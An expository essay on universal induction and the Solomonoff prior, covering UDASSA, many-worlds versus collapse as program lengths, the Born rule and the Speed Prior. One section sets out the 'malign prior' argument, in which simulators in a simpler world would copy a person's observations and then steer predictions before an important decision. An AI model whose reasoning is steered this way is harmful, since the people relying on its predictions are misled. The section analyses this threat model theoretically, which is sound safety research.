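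The choice also affects predictions about what the observer will soon see. Suppose an experimenter flips a fair coin. After heads, one person wakes up in room 0. After tails, two people with identical memories wake up in rooms 0 and 1. If the code gives the room number, it takes one bit in every case, so heads has a weight of 1/2, tails has a weight of $\tfrac12+\tfrac12=1$, and the probability of heads is 1/3. If the code instead lists the people, the only person after heads needs no number and the two people after tails need one bit each. Both outcomes then have a weight of 1, and the probability of heads is 1/2. Philosophers disagree over the same two answers to the Sleeping Beauty puzzle, in which one person wakes up once or twice and can't remember any earlier waking. The answer from universal induction depends on which kind of code is shorter on the chosen machine.

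Both kinds of code also have to translate the state of the world into observations. *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, an essay on agents that reason about the physical world they belong to, calls such translations bridge rules. They have to turn something like a quantum wave function into camera pixels, which makes the hypothesis considerably longer. The essay anticipates the objection that this can't matter much, because universal induction makes only a limited number of mistakes while learning a rule of limited length. The general error bound supports this objection for prediction, but it doesn't limit errors about unseen surroundings, because observations never reveal those errors.

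### Giving weight to moments of experience

Hal Finney's suggestion about Odin was to weight the output of every program and stop asking which program is really running. It belongs to an approach called UDASSA, named after the universal distribution and the "absolute self-selection assumption". According to the wiki page *UDASSA*, Wei Dai first proposed the approach on a mailing list, and Paul Christiano, later known for AI alignment research, seems to have reinvented it in 2011.

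Finney's *Summary of UDASSA* treats conscious beings as patterns of information and defines a pattern's measure as its weight under the Solomonoff prior. UDASSA applies this to observer-moments, which are stretches of experience too short to contain noticeable change. We should expect to find ourselves in moments with a high measure, and Finney uses this to explain features of our lives that raise the measure. The programs that contribute most to a moment's measure are supposed to consist of a world and a rule for reading one brain in it, much like Hutter's $q$ and $s$.

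UDASSA assigns weight to single moments of experience, so it adds up all copies of the present experience, whether or not they will later diverge. This makes it easy to compare hypotheses about one's situation now, but the sum does not distinguish copies that will never find out how they differ from copies that will find out in five minutes.

Supporters use the approach to solve a puzzle about simulated minds. A computer two atoms thick runs a mind and then splits into two layers, each one atom thick and running the same mind. It is hard to say when one mind becomes two. If the location code points to atoms, it can point to either layer both before and after the split, so the total weight stays the same. The same reasoning implies that a simulated person should pay to move to a computer with thicker wires, although nothing would feel different. The solution also depends on the code pointing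 to atoms. If the code numbered whole computers, there would be one to number before the split and two afterwards.

One critique of UDASSA accepts that universal induction may be a good model of reasoning in general but doubts that it helps answer questions about who or where we are. Its most striking objection is that identical people can get unequal weights. Suppose someone wakes up twice, in room 1 and in room 2, without remembering the other waking. The machine reads the room number in binary, and every extra symbol divides a program's weight by three. Since 2 is written as 10, which is one symbol longer than 1, the waking in room 1 has a weight of 3/4 and the waking in room 2 has a weight of 1/4. A bet that wins \$30 in room 1 and loses \$70 in room 2 then seems worth \$5 on average, but a person who accepts it at both wakings always loses \$40 in total.

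No one can spread belief evenly over infinitely many copies, so UDASSA's defenders can answer that some inequality is unavoidable. But that doesn't explain why the length of a room number should matter when there are only two rooms. Some defenders treat the weights as a measure of how much they care about each copy. This makes the bet less puzzling, but it means caring three times as much about one copy as about the other because of their room numbers.

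The critique's other main objection is that nobody knows what the shortest location code looks like. If ten identical people are in rooms numbered with the first ten primes and wear hats that get larger from right to left, the shortest code might use the room numbers, the hat sizes or something no person would think of. It might not even be separate from the code for the world. If the bits that describe the laws also happened to work as an address, the place at that address would take unusually few extra bits to specify. One could guess what the shortest code does and treat the ten people as equally likely, but then the result depends mostly on the guess and very little on the universal distribution.

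Another question in the critique is why we aren't quarks. A rule that reads off the state of a particle seems much shorter than one that recognizes a person's experience, so we might have expected to be something simpler. This is a fair objection to a theory meant to explain why we are observers at all. It matters less for predicting the next observation, because a program that prints a quark's history doesn't print our record, so we can rule it out.

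UDASSA offers an answer to the old worry that you might be a "Boltzmann brain", a brain with exactly your present memories that formed when particles came together by chance. If the universe lasts long enough, such brains could vastly outnumber ordinary people. But the code for finding one among all the random arrangements of matter could be very long, which would give it little weight. If there are $2^{60}$ such brains for every ordinary copy of you and each takes 100 more bits to locate, together they have only $2^{-40}$ times the weight of the ordinary copy. Nobody has worked out the real numbers. Most Boltzmann brains also fall apart at once, so they agree with an ordinary observer only up to the present. A person who is still here a moment later has ruled those out.

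Dai gave up UDASSA in favour of updateless decision theory, in which an agent chooses one policy for all its copies and doesn't need to decide which copy it is. In Dai (2007), *against UD+ASSA, part 2*, he still considers UDASSA a useful stepping stone despite its flaws, and warns that an AI built on it could never accept that uncomputable phenomena exist, whatever evidence it saw.

### Observers inside another world's computer

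If our own location code is long, a shorter program of a quite different kind might print our observations. Xu, in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, develops an argument by Christiano that such programs could contain intelligent beings who copy our observations to influence us.

Xu considers four ways to predict what a person will type next. A program can simulate the person and their immediate surroundings, the whole Earth, our whole universe from its beginning, or another universe whose inhabitants simulate ours. A program that simulates our whole universe is probably shorter than one that simulates only the Earth, because the universe began in a simpler state. But the program must still find the right person and read the typing, which may take a lot of code. The fourth kind of program could omit this code, because the inhabitants of the other universe would find the person.

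They would do so by working out which places in their own world have the shortest location codes. Then they would simulate other worlds, look for people who use the Solomonoff prior to make important decisions, and write those people's records in these places, each followed by the continuation they want the people to expect. A very short program that reads these places would predict our observations correctly until the decision, then print whatever served the inhabitants of that world.

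The worlds could be simple. Xu's example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to the state of their neighbours. Xu estimates that the description takes about 16 bytes, including a few for the rules, eight for a starting pattern and two for a rule that reads one cell at regular intervals. A world with intelligent inhabitants would take an estimated 10 to 1,000 bytes, while the record of someone making an important decision with the Solomonoff prior contains at least a megabyte of information. The inhabitants can also ignore worlds where they have nothing to gain. Xu guesses that they care about one world in a million to one in a billion and one decision in a thousand, which would raise the weight of their predictions by a further 30 to 40 bits.

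However, comparing 1,000 bytes with a megabyte favours the simulators too much. Their short program describes a world, but it must also pick out our record from all the others they might write, just as a program for ordinary physics must pick out our place in the universe.

A reply to Xu compares the two program lengths more carefully. Let $q$ be the program for our universe, $a$ the bits for reading an observer like us, and $N$ the number of such observers among whom the program must choose. The ordinary program has a length of about

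$$|q|+a+\log_2N$$

Let $q'$ be the program for the simulators' universe and $r$ the bits for reading its output. The simulators write only the records of people who use the Solomonoff prior, and $k$ such people live in our universe. Their program has a length of about

$$|q'|+r+|q|+\log_2k$$

The term $|q|$ appears here too because the output has to single out our universe among all those the simulators examine. The simulators' program is therefore shorter when

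$$a+\log_2\frac Nk>|q'|+r$$

The reply assumes that the reading rules $a$ and $r$ have similar lengths and that a universe takes a few hundred bits. If only one person in our universe ever uses the Solomonoff prior, $k$ is 1, and the simulators save all the bits needed to pick this person out from similar observers. According to the reply, there could be more than 100 million of those bits, because a person's life depends on many chance events. If everyone uses the prior, $k$ equals $N$ and the ordinary program is shorter. The first person to consult the prior on a momentous decision would be the most exposed to this problem. The reply ends by calling the problem a curiosity, since nobody has a device that computes the Solomonoff prior.

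The conclusion about the single user depends on how one counts. The number $N$ is so large only because it includes every way that chance events could have turned out, as in a universe with quantum branches. The people who use the prior are also very numerous if counted the same way, so the fraction $k/N$ is what matters. If one in a trillion similar observers uses the prior, the simulators save only 40 bits, too few to offset the few hundred bits needed to describe a universe. On the other hand, reading a person's typing could easily take a few hundred bits more than reading one cell of a grid, and then the simulators win even if everyone uses the prior. The right-hand side of the inequality is only 128 bits with Xu's 16 bytes, but 8,000 bits with 1,000 bytes. The answer depends on lengths that nobody knows and that change with the machine.

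The simulators may also be unable to influence us in the way the argument requires. A program's output tape is write-only, so nothing inside the computed world reveals what the program prints. One critic infers that for every program that prints a 1 in some situation, an equally simple one prints a 0, and that the simulators therefore can't know how to influence us. Xu would answer that the programs aren't equally simple, since reading a cell directly takes less code than reading it and reversing the result. This seems right for a simple grid, but it is less clear for a world in which the places that take the least code to read are at the very beginning, before anyone is alive to control them. Xu replies that a large starting time can have a short description, and that our own observations also begin late in the history of the universe.

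*am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* raises a different difficulty. The Solomonoff prior is uncomputable, so no being inside a program can use it or simulate anyone who does, at least in the strict sense. The argument therefore depends on a gap between the power needed to use the prior and the power needed to understand it well enough to influence it. One reader answered that such gaps are common, because different algorithms for the same problem can differ enormously in efficiency. The simulators could also run our world until someone consults the prior, then prepare a separate record for every answer it might give. Each bit of the answer adds a bit to their location code, but a program for ordinary physics can't compute those bits either, so it needs the same number of extra bits.

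The argument's implications for our surroundings depend on how the simulators behave after the decision. If they falsify a prediction, their program and the ordinary one agree only until then, so the two are in different classes and the next observations will distinguish them. Their program doesn't need extra code to specify when it stops being accurate, because its inhabitants choose the moment. The general error bound still limits the total error that such programs can cause.

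A hypothesis with simulators who never falsify anything is permanently equivalent to ordinary physics, so an observer who treated within-class weights as beliefs would have to allow for the possibility that some of their surroundings are missing. Running time doesn't affect a program's weight under the Solomonoff prior, but it matters to the simulators, who could use their computers for something else. They need our record and have little reason to compute a spaceship that has crossed our horizon. Their program can omit the ship without the 40-bit rule that made Delete so improbable, because the simulators decide to leave it out and their decision adds nothing to the program's length.

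## Many worlds and wavefunction collapse

Yudkowsky used the vanishing spaceship to lead up to an argument about quantum mechanics. In the many-worlds account, every measurement leaves behind parts of the world that nobody here can observe any more, while in the collapse account those parts stop existing. The choice resembles the one between Keep and Delete, because many worlds involves a vastly larger world and collapse involves an additional law. It is harder to settle because the laws of quantum mechanics give only probabilities, and a program has to print the particular results that an observer saw.

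### Two accounts of measurement

Silver atoms have a property called spin. A measurement along the vertical direction always finds it either up or down. Before the measurement, the atom can be in a superposition, a state that combines both possibilities and gives each a number called its amplitude. The wavefunction of a system contains the amplitudes of all its possible states, and the Schrödinger equation determines how they change over time. According to the Born rule, the probability of a result is the square of the size of its amplitude. With amplitudes of about 0.95 for up and 0.32 for down, the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1.

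The Schrödinger equation never selects one of the results. If it also governs the apparatus and the experimenter, a measurement ends in a superposition of an experimenter who saw up and an experimenter who saw down. The older account avoids this by adding a postulate that the wavefunction collapses at a measurement. It jumps at random to one of the results, with probabilities given by the Born rule, and the rest of it disappears. In 1957 Hugh Everett proposed that the wavefunction never collapses. In his account, the many-worlds interpretation, both experimenters exist, each in a separate branch of the wavefunction.

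Tegmark (1996), in *Does the universe in fact contain almost no information?*, illustrates this with an experimenter, Angélica, who measures $n$ atoms with equal chances of up and down and writes the results as a string of bits. The final wavefunction contains a version of her for each of the $2^n$ strings. When $n$ is large, almost all of these versions have seen up about half the time. These versions don't notice one another because of decoherence, in which large objects' constant interaction with their surroundings makes the influence of one branch on another far too small to detect. Even the faint microwave radiation left over from the big bang helps keep a bowling ball in one place to within a small fraction of an atom's radius.

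### Too many worlds

Some physicists think Ockham's razor counts against Everett's many-worlds interpretation. *Ockham's razor and the interpretations of quantum mechanics* (2017) quotes Anton Zeilinger, who asks why anyone should invent so many worlds when other interpretations work without them. Nicolas Gisin has made a similar complaint.

Yudkowsky's answer in *Decoherence is Simple* is the same as for the spaceship. The branches need no extra code because the Schrödinger equation generates them, and someone who wants only one world has to add a rule that removes the others. The many-worlds program uses an enormous amount of memory, but simulating a wavefunction takes exponentially large computing resources in every version of quantum mechanics. Yudkowsky accepts that many worlds raises other questions, such as why two results don't always have equal chances if versions of us see both,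 but he considers the complaint about the number of worlds a plain error in probability theory.

*Classical Many-Worlds Interpretation* (2024) adds that the collapsed wavefunction is in general still a superposition, not a single classical world, so a defender of collapse accepts many coexisting possibilities and removes only some of them. It also compares the complaint to claiming that space ends just outside the solar system and that vibrations on the boundary produce the light we attribute to distant stars.

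These are good answers to an objection about size. They don't show that the program with the shorter law prints what anyone has observed.

### A program that prints no record

In 2012 a LessWrong user called private_messaging objected that universal induction leaves out the many-worlds program. The Solomonoff prior sums over programs whose output begins with the observed record. A program that computes and prints every branch has to join or interleave them on one output tape, so its output doesn't begin with what any particular observer saw. Extracting one observer's record takes more code to select a branch. private_messaging argued that, with this code added, the program resembles the collapse account and only contains the many-worlds program as a part.

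The selection does have to be part of the program. Yudkowsky makes the same point with a lottery. "Someone wins every draw" is a simpler hypothesis than "my friend wins every draw", because the second needs code to single out the friend, which takes about 20 bits with a million tickets. But a fair lottery gives the friend a probability of about $2^{-199}$ of winning ten draws in a row, so if that happens, the hypothesis that names the friend becomes far more probable than the simpler one.

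However, the collapse program also needs bits to select the one world it computes, because its laws don't determine the random results. Tegmark counts one bit for each spin measurement. For $n$ measurements, each with two equally likely results, the many-worlds program needs $n$ bits to choose a branch, and the collapse program needs the same $n$ bits to choose the results.

Let $w$ be the number of bits needed to specify the wavefunction, its law and the translation of physical states into observations. Let $s$ be the length of the rule that selects a branch, and $c$ the length of the rule for collapse, including the code that uses the random bits. The table shows how the comparison depends on what one includes.

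| What one counts | Many worlds | Collapse | Shorter program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laws only | $w$ | $w+c$ | Many worlds |
| Branch choice, but not the random results | $w+s+n$ | $w+c$ | Collapse, if $n$ is large |
| Everything needed to print the record | $w+s+n$ | $w+c+n$ | Depends on $s$ and $c$ |

Yudkowsky's argument uses the top row. One can read private_messaging's argument as using the middle row, although a milder version claims only that the top row is incomplete. Universal induction uses the bottom row, where the many-worlds program has $2^{c-s}$ times the weight of the collapse program, but nobody has calculated $c$ or $s$ for any machine.

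### Selecting a branch or deleting the others

A rough outline of the two programs suggests that $s$ and $c$ may not differ much. Each program evolves the wavefunction until the possible results of a measurement have separated. It then computes the squared magnitude of each result's amplitude, uses random bits from the input tape to choose a result with the right probability, and prints what the observer sees. The collapse program then sets all other branches to zero and rescales the remaining one. The many-worlds program leaves the wavefunction unchanged, but it has to store the choice on its work tape because the next result must come from a branch that grew out of the chosen one.

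A collapse program needs an instruction to delete the other branches, and a many-worlds program needs one to remember which branch was chosen. Both instructions are short. If the deletion takes 30 bits and the memory takes 25, many worlds gets 32 times the weight of collapse. On a machine with a built-in command for rescaling lists of numbers, collapse could get more weight instead. The collapse program also needs an exact definition of a measurement, which critics often complain nobody has given, but a many-worlds program that selects a branch needs an equally exact definition of a branch. The same code might supply both definitions.

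One defender of many worlds argued that a collapse program must be longer, because it has to do everything the many-worlds program does and then look ahead to determine when a branch will never affect the observer again. The rule in Delete had a similar problem with light still on its way to Earth. Another reader answered that a one-world theory needn't refer to an observer, since decoherence spreads the other branches into the surroundings without any extra computation. Decoherence explains why those branches become invisible but doesn't remove them, so a program with only one world still needs some kind of deletion rule.

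The pilot-wave theory of Louis de Broglie and David Bohm keeps the whole wavefunction and adds particles with definite positions, which the wave guides. The 2017 survey quotes Hilary Greaves, who argues that many worlds is more economical because it has no such particles. The saving is smaller than it looks when we compare full programs. The particles mark one branch as the observer's, and the random bits enter through their starting positions, so a program without the particles needs another selection rule.

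Müller compares adding pilot waves to choosing coordinates. His theory predicts that the observer's world has at least one simple description, and he conjectures that the number of equally short descriptions has a fixed upper limit. Readers who treat theories with the same predictions as one hypothesis will accept this and lose interest in $s$ and $c$.

### Experiments that could tell them apart

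No observation can change the ratio $2^{c-s}$ if the two programs agree about every possible record. Whether they agree depends on when the collapse happens. If a single atom's wavefunction collapsed as the atom passed through a pair of slits, the interference pattern behind them would disappear, and experiments show the pattern. A collapse rule therefore has to leave small, isolated systems alone. Some physicists, among them Ghirardi, Rimini and Weber, have proposed definite laws of collapse that change the Schrödinger equation itself. Such a law makes slightly different predictions from many worlds, so it belongs to a different equivalence class, and data can distinguish the two.

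Ćirković (2001), in *Is the Universe Really So Simple?*, describes a thought experiment by the physicist David Deutsch that would test whether observation causes collapse. A quantum computer runs a mind of human intelligence, which observes the spin of an atom. The experimenters then reverse enough of the process to recombine the two branches. The mind remembers having known one definite result, but unless observation causes collapse, a later measurement shows interference that requires both results to have existed. Nobody can build such a computer yet. Ćirković also mentions a proposal by Rainer Plaga to use a well-isolated trapped ion, which might respond to both branches briefly after a measurement.

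Tegmark (1997), in *The Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics*, argues that once decoherence is taken into account, many worlds and the standard collapse account predict the same results in every experiment but one. Each trial of that experiment has two equally likely results, one of which would kill the experimenter at once. If every branch is real, the experimenter supposedly always finds that they have survived, whereas under collapse a long run of survivals is very unlikely.

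Universal induction doesn't support this difference by itself. With Born weights, both programs stop printing the experimenter's observations in half of all cases, so ten survivals have a probability of $2^{-10}$ under each. Many worlds would predict survival with certainty only if its selection rule chose solely among branches where the experimenter is alive. That is another rule, and its length would also have to be counted.

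### Unequal chances

The effect of the selection rule is easier to see when results have unequal chances. Suppose each measurement gives a likely result with probability 0.9 and an unlikely one with probability 0.1. There are still two branches after one measurement and four after two. One rule gives every branch the same weight, and another weights branches by the Born rule. The next table compares these rules for two measurements, where the number of bits is $-\log_2$ of the weight.

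| Results | Born weight | Bits | Equal weight | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely, likely | 0.81 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 2 |
| Likely, unlikely | 0.09 | 3.47 | 0.25 | 2 |
| Unlikely, likely | 0.09 | 3.47 | 0.25 | 2 |
| Unlikely, unlikely | 0.01 | 6.64 | 0.25 | 2 |

A program can get Born weights from fair random bits by reading the bits as a number between 0 and 1. If the likely result of each measurement has weight 0.9, a number below 0.9 makes the first result the likely one. The program then splits the interval from 0 to 0.9 at 0.81, the interval from 0.9 to 1 at 0.99, and so on. Each record corresponds to an interval as long as its Born weight, and a long interval takes few bits to specify. Schmidhuber (1997), in *A Computer Scientist's View of Life, the Universe, and Everything*, relies on this kind of code when he says that the history of our universe is greatly compressible despite its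 noise, with short codes for probable next states and long codes for improbable ones.

A typical record of 1,000 measurements contains about 900 likely and 100 unlikely results. Its cost under the Born rule is

$$-900\log_2 0.9-100\log_2 0.1\approx 469\text{ bits}$$

With equal weights, every record of 1,000 results takes 1,000 bits to encode. The two versions of many worlds therefore assign different probabilities to the same observations, so they aren't observationally equivalent. After 1,000 typical results, the evidence favors the version with Born weights by a factor of $2^{531}$. Even if its selection rule were 500 bits longer than the rule for equal weights, it would still be favored by a factor of $2^{31}$.

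Equal weights also lead to very different expectations. In most branches about half of the results are unlikely ones, and only about one branch in $2^{536}$ contains exactly 100 of them. Tegmark remarks that almost all versions of Angélica agree with the standard probabilities. Simple counting supports this only because both outcomes are equally likely for each of her atoms. Everett extended the argument to other probabilities by weighting the branches, though Tegmark notes that parts of the argument are still controversial.

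The number of branches isn't well defined. If the apparatus responds to an unlikely result by automatically measuring another atom, with equal chances of up and down, there are three branches, and two of them contain the unlikely result. Counting branches then gives that result a probability of 2/3 instead of 1/2, although nothing about the first atom has changed. The Born rule gives the result a probability of 0.1 either way.

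Several physicists and philosophers have tried to derive the Born rule from the rest of quantum mechanics. A successful derivation would be a good reason to prefer Born weights to equal ones, but it wouldn't make $s$ zero. Even if the rule were a theorem, the program would still need instructions for measuring amplitudes and choosing a branch, and those instructions would take some bits.

### A program that prints everything

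A short program that prints the whole numbers in binary will eventually print every possible record without simulating any physics, but stating where our record occurs takes about as many bits as the record itself. private_messaging used an example of this kind to show what goes wrong if we don't count the bits that select a branch.

There are $2^{1000}$ possible records of 1,000 bits, and only one of them begins at any given position in the output. There are fewer than $2^{990}$ addresses shorter than 990 bits, and each gives one position, so these addresses can locate fewer than one in 1,024 of the possible records.

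Hutter notes that the sequence contains every string of a given length equally often in the long run. Whatever our record contains, half of the places where it occurs are followed by a 0 and half by a 1. So someone who has seen the sun rise every morning would have to give even odds that it will rise tomorrow.

Hutter describes a general recipe for theories of this kind. Wherever a theory leaves something unexplained, one postulates a separate universe for each possible value and says that we happen to live in one of them. Many worlds does this with measurement results. But it also has amplitudes, which a selection rule can use to give likely records short addresses. This saves the 531 bits in the last example, and the collapse program saves the same number without containing the other records.

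When quantum outcomes are equally likely, knowing their probabilities does not shorten the description of them. If an observer recorded only fair quantum coin flips, a program that copied random input to the output would make the same predictions as either account of measurement and would be much shorter. A program for quantum mechanics makes up for its length by predicting everything else in the record, such as the colours of heated gases and the fact that the apparatus is still there the next day.

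### A whole that is simpler than its parts

Tegmark's 1996 paper gives a more careful argument that many worlds needs less information. A complete collection can be easier to describe than one of its members. A short program can list all the whole numbers, but an arbitrary number $n$ takes about $\log_2 n$ bits to write down. This example comes from Tegmark's later work, and *The Beginning and the End* (2013) discusses it critically. Similarly, the interval from 0 to 1 has a very short description, while almost every number in it has infinitely many unpredictable digits.

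Tegmark applies this to the universe, which he assumes began in a state with a simple description, perhaps the same everywhere and in every direction. The uncertainty principle forbids a perfectly definite starting state, so this state must contain small superpositions, which gravity enlarges. The result is a wavefunction in which the Earth forms here, a metre further north, and in many other places. This wavefunction is still simple, because a program can compute it from only the starting state and the law. The stars look irregular to us because we see just one branch. Tegmark points out that the argument fails if the wavefunction collapses, since every random result would add information to the state of the world.

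This is a reasonable claim about the wavefunction, but the information doesn't leave the full program. In the terms of Hutter's division between a program $q$ for the world and a program $s$ for the observer's view of it, the random bits belong to $q$ under collapse and to $s$ under many worlds. Moving them from one part to the other doesn't change the total length. (For someone who wants the simplest possible world and doesn't mind a long address within it, Tegmark's argument keeps its force.)

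Ćirković objects for a related reason, comparing Tegmark's universe to Borges's Library of Babel. The library contains every possible book of a certain length, so one sentence can describe all of it, but specifying a particular book still takes a long description. Ćirković argues that physics deals only with the information observers find within their own branch. This is a fair point about what a theory has to predict, but it seems too strict, because the whole wavefunction also matters for interference.

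Schmidhuber's 1997 paper extends the idea to all computable universes. A very short program can run all other programs in parallel, and Everett's many worlds are among the results. Computing all universes takes far less information than computing one particular universe with its noise, so Schmidhuber finds this set-up more attractive. But a program that picks our record out of the results must specify which of those programs produces it, and that takes about as many bits as the program itself. Running the others as well only adds the length of the scheduler. Hutter likewise concludes that locating ourselves in the collection of all universes is as hard as finding an ordinary theory of our own universe.

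Schmidhuber's *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* also says that worlds never really split. Instead, different programs produce the same results for a time and then diverge. It adds that under the universal priors it considers, most possible continuations are much less likely than others, because programs for simple histories have more weight. It also suggests looking for hidden patterns in quantum noise, an idea it connects with a prior that penalizes running time as well. That raises a problem for anyone who accepts the Born rule.

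### A million fair coin flips

The LessWrong post *Born probabilities vs. the universal prior* poses a puzzle about an observer who flips a quantum coin a million times and gets results that look completely random. The Born rule implies that all strings of 1,000 further results are equally likely, but under the universal prior, 1,000 heads should be more likely than a random-looking string. Any program that fits the first million results must already encode them, and adding "now print heads" takes fewer bits than adding a list of 1,000 random results. The post argues that about a hundred simple continuations should outweigh all others, however many flips came before. But real quantum coins don't produce any simple pattern more often than any other string of the same length.

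Random-looking continuations together outweigh the simple ones because there are so many of them, even though 1,000 heads get much more weight than any particular random-looking string. Consider a program that copies all its random input to the output, and another that copies a million bits and then prints heads forever. Both read the same million bits to reproduce the past flips, but the second must also contain the number of bits after which it stops copying. If this number and the instruction to print heads take 30 more bits, the odds after a million flips are about a billion to one in favour of the program that keeps copying.

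Universal induction therefore gives 1,000 heads a probability of about one in a billion, which is far more than $2^{-1000}$ but leaves nearly all the probability for the Born rule's predictions. The sequence could also switch to all tails, to alternating heads and tails, or to the digits of π, and a program for any of these must also specify when to switch. Specifying a switch after $n$ flips takes about $K(n)$ bits, which is at least roughly $\log_2 n$ for most $n$. Since $2^{-K(n)}$ sums to at most one over all $n$, the total probability wasted on such switches is limited, as the general error bound requires.

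Müller gives the example of a completely regular source. After $n$ ones in a row, universal induction gives a zero a probability of about $2^{-K(n)}$, up to a constant factor, which is of the order of $1/n$ for most $n$. The probability is larger when $n$ has an unusually short description. A change is therefore a little more probable under the prior after exactly 1,000,000 flips than after 1,038,417, but an observer would hardly ever notice these exceptions.

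The post notes that the Born rule is one of the hypotheses in the universal mixture, so universal induction can be worse than the Born rule only by a constant factor. It then predicts that this factor will show up in experiments. But the factor applies to the probability of the whole sequence, and most of it reflects the prior's initial uncertainty about the source. Once the fair-coin hypothesis has almost all the weight, nearly every string of 1,000 results gets a probability within about one part in a billion of the Born value. The post also says that anyone can now produce a string of quantum bits whose Solomonoff probability is close to zero. This isn't evidence against the prior, because the Born rule itself gives any particular string of a million fair bits a probability of $2^{-1000000}$.

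The convergence theorem assumes that the quantum law produces the flips. Müller's theory and UDASSA instead treat the universal prior itself as the source of our experiences, so they need a different guarantee. Müller proves that with probability at least $2^{-K(\mu)}$, an observer's chances converge to those of a given computable law $\mu$. He doesn't know whether convergence to some computable law is certain. For an observer who has already seen a million fair-looking results, convergence to the quantum law is more likely than this bound suggests, because those results rule out most of the programs that would have produced something simpler.

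## A prior that charges for running time

Many worlds and collapse may need programs of nearly the same length, but a program that computes every branch can take far longer to run than one that follows a single branch. The Solomonoff prior does not account for running time, but Jürgen Schmidhuber's Speed Prior penalizes long running times. Schmidhuber introduced it in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* and presented it as a new measure of simplicity in *The Speed Prior* (2002).

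### Running every program in phases

The Speed Prior starts from a procedure called FAST, which runs all programs in a series of phases. In phase $i$, FAST runs every program $p$ of at most $i$ bits for $2^{i-|p|}$ steps, starting from the beginning, and records its output. Each extra bit of length halves a program's time within a phase, and each new phase doubles it. Since there are $2^\ell$ strings of $\ell$ bits, the programs of each length together get $2^i$ steps, and the whole phase takes $i\,2^i$ steps.

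Suppose a 3-bit program $p$ prints the observations $x$ after 64 steps, and a 5-bit program $q$ prints them after 8 steps.

| Phase | Steps for $p$ | Steps for $q$ |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 8 | 2 |
| 7 | 16 | 4 |
| 8 | 32 | 8 (prints $x$) |
| 9 | 64 (prints $x$) | 16 |

If $t(p,x)$ is the number of steps that $p$ takes to print $x$, then $p$ first succeeds in phase $|p|+\log_2 t(p,x)$, rounded up to a whole number. The smallest value of this sum over all programs is the Levin complexity of $x$:

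$$Kt(x)=\min_p\big(|p|+\log_2 t(p,x)\big)$$

If no other program does better than $q$, the Levin complexity in this example is 8.

Although FAST runs every program, Schmidhuber concludes that it prints every sequence essentially as quickly as that sequence's fastest program, apart from a constant factor, which may be huge. For example, FAST prints a string of $n$ ones in a number of steps roughly proportional to $n$, because a short program that prints ones at a steady rate receives a fixed share of the time. A computer that listed all bit strings in order of length would need about $n2^n$ steps to reach the same string.

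### From phases to weights

Schmidhuber's basic assumption is that everything that takes more than $t$ steps to compute should have a total probability inversely proportional to $t$. Each phase of FAST takes about twice as long as the one before, so he gives each phase half the probability of the last:

$$S(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{\infty}2^{-i}\sum_{p\,\to_i\,x}2^{-|p|}$$

The inner sum covers the programs that print a string beginning with $x$ in phase $i$.

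A program that succeeds in phase $k$ also succeeds in every later phase, where it has more time. Its total contribution is therefore

$$\big(2^{-k}+2^{-k-1}+\dots\big)\,2^{-|p|}=2\cdot2^{-k}\cdot2^{-|p|}$$

Since $k$ is about $|p|+\log_2 t(p,x)$, the program's weight is, up to a constant factor,

$$\frac{2^{-2|p|}}{t(p,x)}$$

In the example, $p$ contributes $2^{-11}$ and $q$ contributes $2^{-12}$. Although $q$ succeeds a phase earlier, $p$ has twice the weight, because length counts twice and running time once.

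A second procedure, GUESS, produces the same prior and shows where the double count comes from. It tosses a coin until heads comes up and, if that takes $i$ tosses, sets a time limit of $2^i$ steps. It then runs the machine on further coin flips, halving the limit whenever the machine reads another bit. A program that needs $t$ steps can finish only if the original limit was at least $2^{|p|}t$, which has probability of about $2\cdot2^{-|p|}/t$. The coin must also produce the program's $|p|$ bits, which has probability $2^{-|p|}$.

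### Counting length only once

The first proofs of how well such priors predict came from Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*. They also proposed a variant in which length counts once:

$$S_{Kt}(x)=\sum_{p\,\to\,x}\frac{2^{-|p|}}{t(p,x)}$$

Each program's weight is one half raised to the power $|p|+\log_2 t(p,x)$, the quantity that Levin complexity minimizes. A version of GUESS that did not change the time limit when the machine read a bit would give the same prior up to a constant factor. In the small example, the order now reverses, since $p$ has weight $2^{-9}$ and $q$ has weight $2^{-8}$.

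The Kt variant also satisfies Schmidhuber's assumption. The next table gives the other main results. A sequence is "fast" if some program prints its first $n$ bits in polynomial time, which grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$.

| | Speed Prior | Kt variant |
|---|---|---|
| Time to approximate the prior of any $n$-bit string | At most exponential in $n$ | At most doubly exponential in $n$ |
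| Time to compare the next bits of a fast sequence | Polynomial | At most exponential |
| Polynomial time for all strings | Impossible | Impossible |
| Errors in $n$ predictions of a fast sequence | Of order $\log n$ | Of order $\log n$ |
| Loss when the source involves chance | No useful bound known | At most of order $\sqrt{n\log n}$ more than with the true probabilities |

The last entry for the Kt variant applies to sources whose probabilities a computer can estimate to within a constant factor in polynomial time. Each prediction's loss lies between 0 and 1.

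Both priors are computable because, unlike with $M(x)$, one can bound how much an estimate is missing. After $k$ phases of FAST, all later phases together can add at most $2^{-k}$ to the Speed Prior of $x$. For the Kt variant, programs longer than $k$ bits could still add as much as $1/(k+1)$. An accurate estimate of the variant therefore needs a number of phases exponential in $n$, and since each phase takes about twice as long as the last, the bound on the total time is doubly exponential.

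The impossibility proof resembles Putnam's construction. If a computer could approximate the Kt variant in polynomial time, it could also generate, in polynomial time, a sequence that the approximation gets wrong at every step. But the error bound allows only about $\log n$ errors on such a sequence.

The logarithm in the error bound comes from penalizing running time. Under the Solomonoff prior, the total expected error has a fixed limit that depends on the complexity of the source. The Kt variant adds a penalty of $3\log_2 n$ bits for a program that needs $n^3$ steps to produce $n$ bits. This penalty is about 60 bits for a million observations and keeps growing slowly.

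Sources that involve chance are a problem for Schmidhuber's original version. A typical record of $n$ fair coin tosses has no program much shorter than $n$ bits, so counting length twice gives it a weight of about $2^{-2n}$, while its true probability is $2^{-n}$. Filan and colleagues suspect that no bound like the one for the Kt variant holds for the original version, but left the question open.

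### Many branches or one

Suppose program A computes $2^{30}$ branches of a wavefunction and takes $2^{70}$ steps to print our observations. Program B has $c$ more bits of code, follows only our branch and takes $2^{40}$ steps. Both need the same bits to specify which branch is ours, so those bits cancel. The weight of B divided by that of A is

$$\underbrace{2^{-c}}_{\text{Solomonoff}}\qquad\underbrace{2^{30-c}}_{\text{Kt variant}}\qquad\underbrace{2^{30-2c}}_{\text{Speed Prior}}$$

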